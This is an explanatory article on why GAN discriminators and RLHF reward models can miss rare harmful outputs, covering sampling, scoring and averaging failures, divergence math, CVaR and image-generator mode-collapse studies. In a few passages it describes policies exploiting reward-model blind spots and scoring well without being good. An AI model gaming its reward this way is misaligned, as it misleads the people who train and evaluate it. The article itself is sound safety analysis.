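# Rare behaviors that learned reward models and discriminators fail to penalize

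## How a learned critic can miss a rare behavior

Many AI systems learn from scores that a second model produces. An image generator may learn from a classifier that estimates whether each picture is real, and a chatbot may learn from a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. A *learned critic* is any trained model whose scores train another model. (In reinforcement learning, "critic" also refers to something different, the value function, which forecasts future reward.) Learned critics let developers train toward qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as realism or helpfulness.

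The model being trained, called the *policy*, is a probability distribution over outputs or, for a robot, over actions. A critic can only score what the policy produces during training, and training aims to raise the average of those scores. Both are problems when a behavior is very rare and very harmful. A chatbot that recommends a fatal drug dose once in a million answers may well finish training before any critic has scored such an answer. Over a billion answers to the public, it would recommend the dose about a thousand times.

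### Discriminators and reward models

A *discriminator* is a classifier trained to tell a model's outputs from real data or from an expert's behavior. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, paired one with a generator, a network that turns random noise into, say, an image. The discriminator D assigns each item x a probability D(x) that it came from the real data. Its training raises the quantity

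average of log D(x) over real data + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated outputs

and the generator's training lowers it. The two networks take turns. For any fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best possible discriminator is D(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)), where P(x) is the probability of x in the real data and Q(x) its probability under the generator. An item equally common in both gets a score of one half, and an item that the generator produces but the real data never contain gets zero.

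A *reward model* is a model trained on human comparisons to give each response a score. Labelers see several responses to one prompt and mark which they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in this form: the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes

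loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response scores three points higher, and 3.05 when it scores three points lower.

The score gap in this model is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. If labelers choose A over B 95 percent of the time, the best-fitting gap is about 2.9, and it grows as they approach unanimity. The gap does not directly measure how much harm B would do. Labelers might reject a garbled sentence as consistently as they reject a response recommending a fatal dose, and the data would then support the same gap for both.

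Reinforcement learning from human feedback (*RLHF*) trains a policy to raise a reward model's score. The standard objective is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

Here the reference is usually the policy before this stage of training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(A ‖ B) is the average, over outputs drawn from A, of the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and swapping A and B generally changes its value. The number β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. Developers include the penalty because a policy optimized hard enough against a reward model tends to find outputs that score well but are not good. According to the textbook, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use this penalty.

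### Where the penalty gets lost

A rare behavior can escape correction at three separate points, and they call for different remedies.

A *sampling failure* occurs when the behavior never comes up in training, so the critic never scores it. Reinforcement learning generally samples outputs from the policy itself, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that this may produce low-reward outputs only infrequently. It adds that methods which train directly on a fixed set of preference pairs may not generalize to bad outputs missing from the set. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early and influential case, InstructGPT. OpenAI used only 33,000 prompts to train its reward model, with four to nine responses ranked for each, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.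 Labelers also noted whether outputs contained violence, harmful advice and the like. Most of these categories turned up too seldom for the researchers to find statistically significant differences between models, even though these are fairly ordinary harms, far more common than one in a million.

In a *scoring failure*, the critic evaluates the behavior but scores it too favorably. A *blind spot* is a kind of output that a critic overrates. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the limited set of human-labeled examples, which cannot cover everything a policy might write. They found that popular reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. Accuracy figures do little to reveal such blind spots. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training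 group 69.6 percent of the time, give or take 0.9 percentage points. A kind of response that appears in one comparison out of 100,000 can change that figure by at most 0.001 percentage points.

The remaining failure is the *averaging failure*, in which the critic scores the behavior correctly but the low score barely affects the average. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, observe that very safe responses can offset harmful ones when training limits only the expected harm. If a reward model scores a harmful answer ten points below an ordinary one, and the harmful answer occurs once in a million responses, it lowers the mean score by 0.00001 points. An update that improves ordinary answers by 0.0001 points and makes the harmful answer ten times as common would still raise the mean. All else being equal, an averaged objective favors a policy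 without the behavior, but the difference is so small that almost any other gain can outweigh it.

### Dropped modes and added modes

A *mode* is a cluster of similar outputs, such as pictures of cats or polite refusals, that carries some share of a distribution's probability. A model can make two opposite errors with modes, and much of the literature on discriminators concerns only one of them. *Mode dropping* is when a generator fails to produce a kind of output found in the real data. An *added mode* is a kind of output that the trained model produces but that is absent from the real data or the expert's behavior.

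Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, describe a generator's quality in terms of recall, the ability to cover the full diversity of the data, and precision, the ability to produce plausible samples. Dropping modes lowers recall, and adding modes lowers precision. Li and Malik complain that researchers seldom measured recall and instead judged generators by how good the samples looked.

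A catastrophic behavior is usually an added mode, something the expert would not do, since competent doctors don't recommend fatal doses and competent drivers don't steer into crowds. Dropping one of the expert's behaviors can also lead a policy to add one. A driving policy that has dropped the expert's emergency stop must do something else in that moment, and if it drives on, that added behavior does the damage.

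The two errors also affect a discriminator's scores differently. An added mode produces outputs that can get low scores, but a dropped mode leaves no output to score. If an otherwise perfect generator drops a mode that holds a millionth of the data, the best possible discriminator lowers its score for every output from 0.5 to 0.49999975, and the generator gets no other signal of the error.

### A policy that copies an expert except with probability *e*

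For example, let P be the expert's distribution over outputs. Suppose the policy copies the expert perfectly, except that with probability *e* it samples from B, a distribution over outputs the expert never produces. The policy's distribution is then Q = (1 − *e*)P + *e*B.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with the best possible discriminator their training quantity equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q. This divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

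JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

On the expert's outputs, M is (1 − *e*/2) times P. On the bad outputs, M is half of Q. So the two terms are, for small *e*,

KL(P ‖ M) = −ln(1 − *e*/2) ≈ *e*/2

KL(Q ‖ M) = (1 − *e*) ln[(1 − *e*)/(1 − *e*/2)] + *e* ln 2 ≈ −*e*/2 + *e* ln 2.

The *e*/2 terms cancel, which leaves JSD ≈ ½ *e* ln 2, or about 0.35*e*, in nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). This result doesn't depend on what B contains, so a spelling mistake and a fatal dose give the same divergence if they occur at the same rate.

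The individual scores lead to the same conclusion. The best discriminator identifies every bad output with certainty and assigns it D = 0. In the original loss, this makes log(1 − D) equal to 0, compared with about −0.69 for an ordinary output. Each bad output therefore has a loss about 0.69 nats higher than an ordinary one, which raises the generator's average loss by about 0.69*e*.

Dropping a mode of weight *e* gives the same 0.35*e*. The real data now have the extra piece and the generator lacks it, so P and Q trade places, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric. The KL divergence is not, and it separates the two errors sharply:

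| Error of weight *e* | KL(data ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ data) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added mode | about *e* | infinite | about 0.35*e* |
| Dropped mode | infinite | about *e* | about 0.35*e* |

The infinities come from division by zero. In the added-mode row, KL(policy ‖ data) averages the logarithm of Q/P over the policy's outputs, and P is zero on the bad ones. KL(data ‖ policy) averages only over the expert's outputs, where the policy's probability is lower by a factor of 1 − *e*, so it equals −ln(1 − *e*), which is about *e* when *e* is small. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) describe the same contrast more generally in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. KL(data ‖ policy) puts an extreme penalty on missing parts of the data and almost none on fake-looking outputs, while KL(policy ‖ data) does the reverse.

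In theory, training with KL(policy ‖ data) would prevent added modes, and many generators do something close to this. They train to raise log D instead of lowering log(1 − D). Li and Malik report that with a perfect discriminator this variant minimizes KL(policy ‖ data) minus a bounded quantity, so in theory an added mode still incurs an infinite penalty. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) notes that the variant's weak penalty on dropped modes is one proposed explanation for mode dropping in image generators.

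A trained network does not impose that penalty, first because its scores are finite. Suppose a discriminator gives a fake output a probability of being real of D = one in a billion. The penalty −log D is then about 21 nats, which at *e* = one in a million adds only 0.00002 nats to the average. More generally, if a critic's log-scale score can reach at most F, it can add at most *e* × F to the average in this example. F would have to be a million for the average penalty to reach one nat.

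A critic also learns about the expert from a limited number of samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can use N samples to certify, with high confidence and for every distribution, a KL divergence greater than ln N. Their proof assumes complete knowledge of the first distribution (here the policy) and samples from the second (here the expert). It replaces the second distribution with a mixture that draws from the first with probability 1/N and from the second otherwise. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from the mixture include no draws from the first distribution and so look like samples from the second, even though the first distribution's divergence from the mixture is at most ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the limit for methods that have only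 samples from both distributions, as a discriminator does.

The same construction works on the contaminated policy. If an expert did the bad thing once in a billion outputs, a billion samples would contain no example of it more than a third of the time. Against that expert, a policy with *e* = one in a million has a KL divergence of about 0.000006 nats instead of infinity. McAllester and Stratos acknowledge that stronger assumptions about the distributions might avoid the limit. A critic that generalizes well from similar bad outputs relies on such assumptions, but it is hard to check in advance whether they hold for a behavior nobody has seen.

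Li and Malik also point out that training uses a finite dataset in place of the true data distribution, and that any output not in the dataset has probability zero under it. If applied exactly, the infinite penalty would fall on every new picture or sentence, harmless or not, so a usable critic has to smooth it away.

The KL penalty in RLHF does not make up for what the critic misses, even though its direction, KL(policy ‖ reference), appears favorable. It compares the policy with a reference model rather than with a faultless expert. If the reference already recommends the fatal dose in one of every million answers, a policy that does so at the same rate incurs no penalty for it. A hundredfold rise, to one in 10,000, adds about 0.0004 nats before multiplication by β. Implementations also estimate the penalty from outputs that the policy generates during training, so a behavior absent from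 those outputs does not affect the estimate.

### One in a million, in training and in use

If a behavior has probability *e* on each independent output, the chance that N outputs contain no instance is (1 − *e*)^N, or roughly exp(−*e*N). For *e* = one in a million:

| Outputs sampled | Expected instances | Chance of no instance |
|---|---|---|
| 31,000 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |
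| 3,000,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically zero |

The first row matches InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts, with one response to each. The second matches the textbook's rough size for the standard recipe around the time ChatGPT came out. Recipes have since grown to many more rounds and much more computation, so a behavior now has to be rarer for the sampling failure to occur. But the number of users has grown too. OpenAI has reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of a billion users received one answer, a behavior that occurs once in a million answers would appear about a thousand times.

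Assuming that sampled outputs are independent can overstate the chance of seeing a rare behavior. A rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt has the same small chance of producing the behavior, or that one prompt in a million produces it every time. In the second case, sampling more responses to the same prompts doesn't help. A developer who samples 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts gets a million outputs but still has a 99 percent chance of not including a prompt that triggers the behavior.

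*Importance sampling* is the standard statistical method for handling rare events. It draws samples from a *proposal model*, which produces the rare event often, then reweights them to recover the event's true frequency. If a proposal model gives the fatal dose in half of its answers while the policy gives it once in a million, each instance gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths. The estimated rate stays correct on average, and a few hundred samples contain plenty of examples to learn from. The hard part is building a proposal model that produces a failure nobody has yet observed.

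### Conditional value at risk

The usual remedy for the averaging failure is to change which outcomes are averaged. The *tail* is the small fraction of outputs with the worst outcomes, and *conditional value at risk*, or *CVaR*, is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. The measure comes from finance, where *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines a portfolio's value at risk at the 95 percent level as the smallest amount that the loss has a 95 percent chance of not exceeding. CVaR at that level is the expected loss when the loss is at least that amount. Because low rewards are bad, Liu and colleagues average the lowest fraction α of the scores.

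Suppose ten responses from a policy get the scores 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 2 and −10. The mean is 5. With α = 20 percent, the tail consists of the two worst scores, the value at risk is 2, and CVaR is (2 − 10)/2 = −4. With α = 10 percent, CVaR is −10, and with α = 100 percent, it equals the mean. A policy whose responses all score 4 has a lower mean (4 versus 5) but a higher CVaR at α = 20 percent (4 versus −4).

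Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a way to compute CVaR without sorting out the tail first. In the reward version that Liu and colleagues use, one picks a threshold η and calculates

η − (1/α) × average shortfall below η,

where scores above η count as a shortfall of zero. The largest value that any choice of η can produce is the CVaR. With η = 2 in the example, only the −10 falls short, by 12, so the average shortfall over ten responses is 1.2 and the result is 2 − 5 × 1.2 = −4. Because the formula needs nothing more than an average over samples, it suits gradient-based training.

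CVaR relies on the critic's scores, so it leaves out of the tail any bad output that the critic fails to penalize, and it can't account for outputs that were never sampled. The choice of α, the fraction of outputs in the tail, also limits how much it can help. Training on the worst 5 percent multiplies the weight of each output there by 20, which raises a one-in-a-million behavior to only one in 50,000. A much smaller α would give the behavior more weight, but nearly every sample would then fall outside the tail and contribute very little to training the policy.

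The RLHF version has another weakness. The objective that Liu and colleagues describe takes the worst fraction of responses *to each prompt*, then takes an ordinary average over prompts. This puts extra weight on harm that is spread thinly over all prompts. But if one prompt in a million triggers the harm every time, all the responses to that prompt are equally bad, so its CVaR equals its mean, and the outer average still dilutes the harm by a factor of a million.

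## Image generators that lost rare content

Some of the earliest evidence that a learned critic can overlook part of a distribution comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn from a discriminator. Images suit this research because researchers can compare the generated pictures with the training data. If many photographs in a dataset contain people and very few generated pictures do, researchers can tell that something is missing and often what it is. Nearly all of this evidence concerns dropped modes, though, so it bears less directly on harmful added modes than it first appears to.

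### The two generator losses

In each generator update of GAN training, the generator produces a batch of images. The training algorithm computes how small changes in the generator's parameters would change the discriminator's score for each image, averages these gradients over the batch, and takes a small step along the average. The generator never receives a real image, so all its information about the data comes from the discriminator's scores on images it already produces.

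Goodfellow and colleagues proposed two losses for the generator, each averaged over generated images:

original loss = log(1 − D)

non-saturating loss = −log D

Both losses fall as the score D rises, so both favor convincing images. But when the discriminator confidently rejects an image, the original loss barely responds to small changes in the image. Arjovsky and Bottou measured this with a DCGAN, an early GAN built from convolutional networks. They froze a partly trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it. As the discriminator improved, the gradient of the original loss shrank, in one case by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates. The non-saturating loss avoids this problem and came into wide use.

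The choice of generator loss changes which images in a batch matter most. In *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks*, Eide, Solberg and Kåsen write each image's contribution as a weight times the gradient of the discriminator's log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)). The weight is D under the original loss, which favors images that already look real, and 1 − D under the non-saturating loss, which favors images that look fake.

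Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs, but 99 percent of the generated images show cats. With the best possible discriminator, the weights work out as follows:

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real images | 50% | 50% |
| Share of generated images | 99% | 1% |
| Discriminator's score D | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Generated share × weight, original loss | 0.33 | 0.0098 |
| Generated share × weight, non-saturating loss | 0.66 | 0.0002 |

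Cats outweigh dogs by about 34 to 1 under the original loss and by about 3,400 to 1 under the non-saturating loss. Dogs are rare in the batch, and each dog that does appear already has a high score and so gets almost no weight. If a change that improves the cats damages the parameters that produce dogs, the cats will usually win. Dogs then become rarer still and lose more influence. Once they are far below their real share, making them ten times rarer cuts their total weight about a hundredfold. (The gradients that these weights multiply also vary in size and direction, so the table gives only part of each mode's influence.)

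Eide and colleagues saw this happen on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After 1,000 passes through the data, a simple generator with the non-saturating loss produced 75 percent ones, 15 percent sevens, 10 percent nines and almost no other digits. They then tried a loss that keeps the original weights within each batch but scales up the batch's whole gradient to keep it from vanishing. With this loss, the generator produced all ten digits, although 45 percent were still ones. In another comparison, they gave both losses gradients of equal length so that only the weights differed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the non-saturating version still consistently suffered *mode collapse*, in which a generator's output shrinks to a narrow range.

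These networks were deliberately simple. On MNIST, stopping training early or adding regularization mostly solved the problem, and stronger generators often include other features that counteract it. The weighting explains how a generator can lose a mode, but doesn't imply that every GAN will.

The other common explanation is that the non-saturating loss only weakly penalizes dropped modes. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, with an optimal discriminator, its updates lower KL(policy ‖ data) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded. Dropping a mode of weight *e* raises this difference by about 0.31*e*, compared with 0.69*e* under the original loss, so the penalty is less than half as large. The difference is still lowest when the generator matches the data exactly, so a generator with enough capacity would gain nothing by dropping a mode. The sample weights help explain why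 training can drop modes anyway.

### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

These calculations assume the best possible discriminator, and a real one has a limited number of parameters. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied what such a network can detect. They define the *neural net distance* between two distributions as the largest gap that any discriminator of a given size can produce between its average scores:

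distance(P, Q) = maximum over D of |average of D over P − average of D over Q|.

Now draw m images from the real distribution P, and let Q be a generator that picks at random among those m images and can produce nothing else. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs it can produce, so Q has a support of m images, while P may have a practically unlimited one. Arora and colleagues proved that the distance between P and Q is almost certainly no more than ε if m is at least about

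p × log(p/ε) / ε²

where p is the number of parameters in the discriminator. (This version leaves out constants and terms for how sharply scores can change with the parameters.)

The proof works because only a limited number of discriminators differ meaningfully. For any one discriminator, the average score over m random images is probably close to the average over all of P, and the chance of an error larger than ε shrinks roughly like exp(−ε²m). Neighboring parameter settings give nearly the same scores, so a grid of roughly (p/ε)^p settings can represent the infinitely many possible ones. Multiplying the size of the grid by the chance of an error at each point bounds the chance that *any* discriminator has a large error. This bound becomes tiny once ε²m is well above p log(p/ε). The same m images then match P closely for every discriminator with p parameters, including whichever one training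 finds.

Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its size limits what it can detect. The generator doesn't have to memorize its training set either, since any m fresh draws from P would fool the discriminator equally well. Comparing generated images with their nearest training images, a common check for memorization, would therefore miss the problem.

The theorem proves that a generator with a small support could nearly fool the discriminator, but not that training would produce one. The support can also be large in absolute terms. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million before including the logarithmic factor.

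If a generator drops a single rare mode of weight *e*, the average of a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most *e*, however large the discriminator is. The theorem is hardly needed to show this. It covers a broader loss, in which a generator drops a vast number of modes together and the average scores still barely change.

### Counting duplicate faces

Whether real GANs lose variety on this scale was an open question, and nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of pictures to find out. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a test based on the birthday paradox. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is already above 50 percent, even though there are 366 possible birthdays. In general, duplicates become likely once a sample reaches about the square root of the number of possibilities. The test has four steps:

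1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to select the 20 closest pairs.
3. Inspect those pairs by eye for duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If batches of size s often contain duplicates, the support is probably about s² images.

A GAN starts from continuous noise, so two of its outputs almost never match pixel for pixel. Arora and Zhang therefore counted pairs that a person would consider essentially the same picture.

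The first tests used generators trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a DCGAN, a batch of about 400 faces had at least a 50 percent chance of containing a duplicate, which implies that the generator could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. Both generators could produce fewer distinct faces than the training set contained, but they had not simply memorized it.

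The 160,000 figure is a rule of thumb. If a generator picks evenly among N images, the chance of a duplicate in a batch of s images is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). A 50 percent chance at s = 400 gives N ≈ 115,000. Arora and Zhang also found a 90 percent chance in batches of 640, which gives N ≈ 89,000. The two estimates are reasonably consistent for a method that relies on human judgment.

Adversarially Learned Inference (ALI) did better. It trains an additional network that maps images back to noise, and its discriminator judges images and noise together. Batches of about 1,000 ALI faces had a 50 percent chance of containing a duplicate, which implies that ALI can produce about a million distinct faces. That is about five times the size of the training set but still far below the variety of human faces. Arora and Zhang gave ALI a discriminator about the same size as the DCGAN's, so discriminator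 size is unlikely to explain the difference.

The CIFAR-10 test used a Stacked GAN, the best-scoring generator on that dataset at the time. This GAN takes the class as an input, so each class could be tested separately. Pixel distance was a poor guide to similarity for these images, so the test used features from an image classifier.

| Class | Batch size for a 50% chance of a duplicate | Implied support |
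|---|---|---|
| Automobile, frog | 50 | 2,500 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 10,000 |
| Horse | 200 | 40,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 90,000 |
| Airplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 250,000 |

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images of each class, so the generator's automobiles and frogs were less varied than the data it learned from. It could produce about a hundred times as many distinct airplanes as automobiles. A single diversity score for the whole generator would have hidden this difference.

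Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight widths, from 16 to 128 channels in the first layer, or roughly a 64-fold range in size. The implied support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off. This fits the theorem, in which the required support is close to proportional to p. They suggest the plateau may appear because adding useful capacity eventually requires other changes, such as more layers. They call the experiment a crude first test, and it used only one type of network.

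The birthday test can underestimate support if a generator strongly favors a few images. Suppose a generator produces one image 10 percent of the time and spreads the remaining probability over billions of others. A batch of 20 would contain that image at least twice about 61 percent of the time, and the s² rule would give a support of only 400. Arora and Zhang reply that such a heavy concentration would itself be a failure of training. Their similarity measures could also have missed some duplicates, which would make the true support smaller than the estimates. The test works poorly on blurry images, so they couldn't get a clear result for variational autoencoders, an older type of generator that learns without a discriminator. They also couldn't tell whether the adversarial loss caused the lower diversity of GANs.

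For rare behavior, a more important limitation is that counting duplicates does not identify what is missing. A generator could produce an enormous number of distinct images, none of which shows a person wearing a hat. It could also produce a disturbing image once in a million outputs without noticeably changing the number of duplicates.

### People missing from churches

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues looked for the missing content by comparing 10,000 generated images with 10,000 training images. They used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, to measure how much area each kind covered. People, cars and fences covered less area in images from a Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches than in the real photographs. A version of the same model trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets,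 lamps and several kinds of furniture.

To summarize the differences, they defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance. It adds the squared differences in the average area of each kind of object to a term for differences in how those areas vary together. Lower values are better.

| Bedroom images compared with the training data | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
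| Another random sample of the real photographs | 5.57 |

StyleGAN, the newest of the three generators, came much closer to the real data but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. WGAN-GP did worst, even though it uses neither of the two losses described above. Its loss approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The architectures also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, but generators trained without the non-saturating loss can evidently miss content too.

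A low count of people could mean that the generator left them out or drew them too badly for the segmentation network to recognize. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs of people and looked for the closest images that the generator could make. Searching through all 15 layers of the Progressive GAN worked poorly, so they searched for an input to its later layers instead. Those layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't produce an image, the generator can't either. The method reconstructed the generator's own images almost perfectly, so a large error on a real photograph was unlikely to come from the search.

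The generator left large human figures out of its reconstructions and drew the scenes as if nobody had been there, rather than rendering the figures as smears or distorted bodies. It also left out the parallel bars of a fence. Bau and colleagues point out that a generator can skip objects that are too hard for it and still produce images of high average quality.

Rarity doesn't fully explain which objects disappeared. Bau and colleagues note that the church generator neglected some classes, such as people, that were more common in the training data than classes it drew, such as fountains. They leave the reason open. The method also reveals little about very rare content, because an object found in one of every million photographs would have only a 1 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000.

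### From missing content to harmful content

A discriminator's failure to penalize a generator that leaves people out of church images doesn't show that a critic would miss a rare catastrophe, because a church with nobody in front of it is a plausible photograph. Drawing mangled people instead would have added a mode, and the discriminator could have given those images low scores. Under the non-saturating loss, an obviously fake image gets a weight close to 1, about twice the weight of an image that is equally common in the real and generated data. Leaving people out may have been the easiest way for the generator to avoid that penalty.

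On this reading, dropped modes are partly a side effect of a critic that effectively penalizes bad outputs. Arjovsky and Bottou likewise trace both the good-looking images and the lost modes of GANs to the uneven penalties of KL(policy ‖ data). The theorem from Arora and colleagues also fits, because the generator in their construction outputs only real samples from the data and so loses much of the data's variety without adding anything bad.

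But discriminators don't always eliminate bad outputs, even common ones. Arora and Zhang also tested a DCGAN trained on about three million photographs of bedrooms. The closest pairs in its output were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern. They counted 43 such images in a batch of 900, or nearly 5 percent. No real bedroom looks like that, so the generator had added a mode that the real images lacked. This mode was almost 50,000 times as common as a one-in-a-million behavior.

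At that rate, a batch of 100 images would contain about five corrupted ones. The discriminator must therefore have had many chances to score them, so sampling failure can't explain the pattern. Arora and Zhang describe it as a form of underfitting, meaning the generator had not learned the data well enough. They don't report the discriminator's scores for these images, so there are at least two possible explanations. The discriminator may have overrated the pattern, or it may have scored the pattern correctly without giving the generator a useful direction for improvement.

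Theory supports both possibilities, that the discriminator's scores are wrong and that they are correct but don't help the generator. Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that training directly constrains a discriminator's scores only on real and generated images. Its scores for other images can be wrongly high, and a generator that follows the gradient may move toward those images. Arjovsky and Bottou analyzed a nearly perfect discriminator whose outputs and gradients contain independent random errors. They proved that the non-saturating update then has infinite variance and no preferred direction. They concede that assuming fully independent errors is too strong, but in their DCGAN experiments the gradients became larger and noisier as the discriminator improved.

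The bedroom result is a counterexample to the idea that a discriminator will reliably remove any unrealistic output it is shown, though it is a single observation about an early generator and concerns a noise pattern rather than a dangerous act. A behavior that occurs once in a million outputs would be even less likely to be removed. Most batches would contain no example of it, and even with full weight it would make up only about two millionths of the total weight.

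The remedies for the two errors differ as well. Che and colleagues trained an additional network to map each real image to a noise input from which the generator could reconstruct it. They rewarded the generator for making these reconstructions accurate and convincing, so every real image, including the rare ones, contributed to the generator's training. They tested the method on images of three-digit numbers, which have 1,000 possible values, some more common than others. Across four versions of the test, an ordinary DCGAN failed to produce an average of 89 to 205 of the numbers. With the extra training, it failed to produce an average of 32 to 72.

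That approach works because the dataset already contains examples of whatever the generator has dropped. It cannot be used directly on a harmful behavior that a model has added, because the expert's data contain no examples of that behavior. Someone would have to find or construct them first.

### Adversarial losses in recent generators

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps. Adversarial losses now often help speed them up through distillation, which trains a "student" model to do the same job in one or a few steps. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a one-step student with the non-saturating loss as its only objective for matching real images. They compared it with seven earlier one-step versions of the same diffusion model, SDXL, all of which used some form of adversarial training, usually alongside other objectives.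 *NitroFusion2* (2026) also trains a few-step student to raise a discriminator's score.

*ROAD* also contains newer evidence that training can create blind spots. Its discriminator receives a random mixture of each image's features, which earlier methods chose once and left unchanged. Li and colleagues found that with a fixed mixture, image quality improved quickly and later deteriorated. They also trained simple classifiers to tell real images from generated ones, using either the original mixture or a new random one. The task was harder with the original mixture, so the generator's remaining errors were least detectable in the features used to train it. Replacing the mixture every 5,000 steps lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 14.54 to 12.08. The experiment measured average differences between sets of images, so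 it does not show whether a new mixture would expose a rare failure.

Loss of variety also persists. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) report in their survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, that GANs still suffer from mode collapse when they learn from small datasets. They note that data are often scarce in manufacturing and healthcare, where anomalous events seldom occur. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found surprisingly little variation when they repeatedly gave the same prompt to SDXL-Turbo or Flux.1 schnell, which are distilled diffusion models. SDXL-Turbo, one of the seven generators in the *ROAD* comparison, was trained with both an adversarial loss and another distillation objective, so the adversarial loss may not be the cause of its low variation.

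*Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) points out that repetition within one prompt is also different from the losses that Bau and colleagues found. A model might draw every breed of dog when users ask for each by name, yet return almost the same dog whenever they ask for "a dog." The main results for *ROAD* cover image quality, agreement with the prompt and predicted human preference, but include no separate measure of recall, so they don't show how much of the real data's variety the generator has lost.

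## Measures of coverage and what they can detect

The birthday test counts distinct images, and segmentation statistics reveal missing objects, but each detects only one kind of failure. For general comparisons, researchers use metrics that compare a sample of real items with a sample of generated ones and return one or two numbers. Some of these metrics respond to dropped modes, some to added modes and some to both, but all respond very weakly when the mode is rare.

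### The Fréchet inception distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which became the most popular metric for image generators. It passes every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the activity of a late layer as a list of numbers, the image's *features*. It then compares the mean m and covariance matrix C of the generated features with the mean m_r and covariance matrix C_r of the real ones:

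FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^½)

Here Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Heusel and colleagues chose the formula because it gives the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions. Real features need not be Gaussian, so two quite different collections of images could have an FID of zero if the means and covariances of their features matched.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real data have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator copies them perfectly, except that with probability *e* = 0.0001 it draws from a cluster of the same width centered at 10. Its mean is then 0.001. Its variance is about 1 + 0.0001 × 10² = 1.01, so its standard deviation is about 1.005, and

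FID ≈ 0.001² + 0.005² ≈ 0.000026.

For a rare cluster D standard deviations away that appears at rate *e*, the FID is roughly *e*²(D² + D⁴/4), so the effect shrinks with the square of the rate. With D = 10, it is 0.000026 at a rate of one in 10,000 and 0.0000000026 at one in a million. Even if the real mean and standard deviation were known exactly, sampling noise would give 10,000 draws from a perfect generator an average FID of about 0.00015, nearly six times the effect of a cluster at one in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 from a generator with that rate would also contain no bad output 37 percent of the time.

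Heusel and colleagues tested FID on contaminated data by replacing some photographs of celebrities with unrelated images. FID rose steadily with contamination, but the lowest level they tried was 25 percent.

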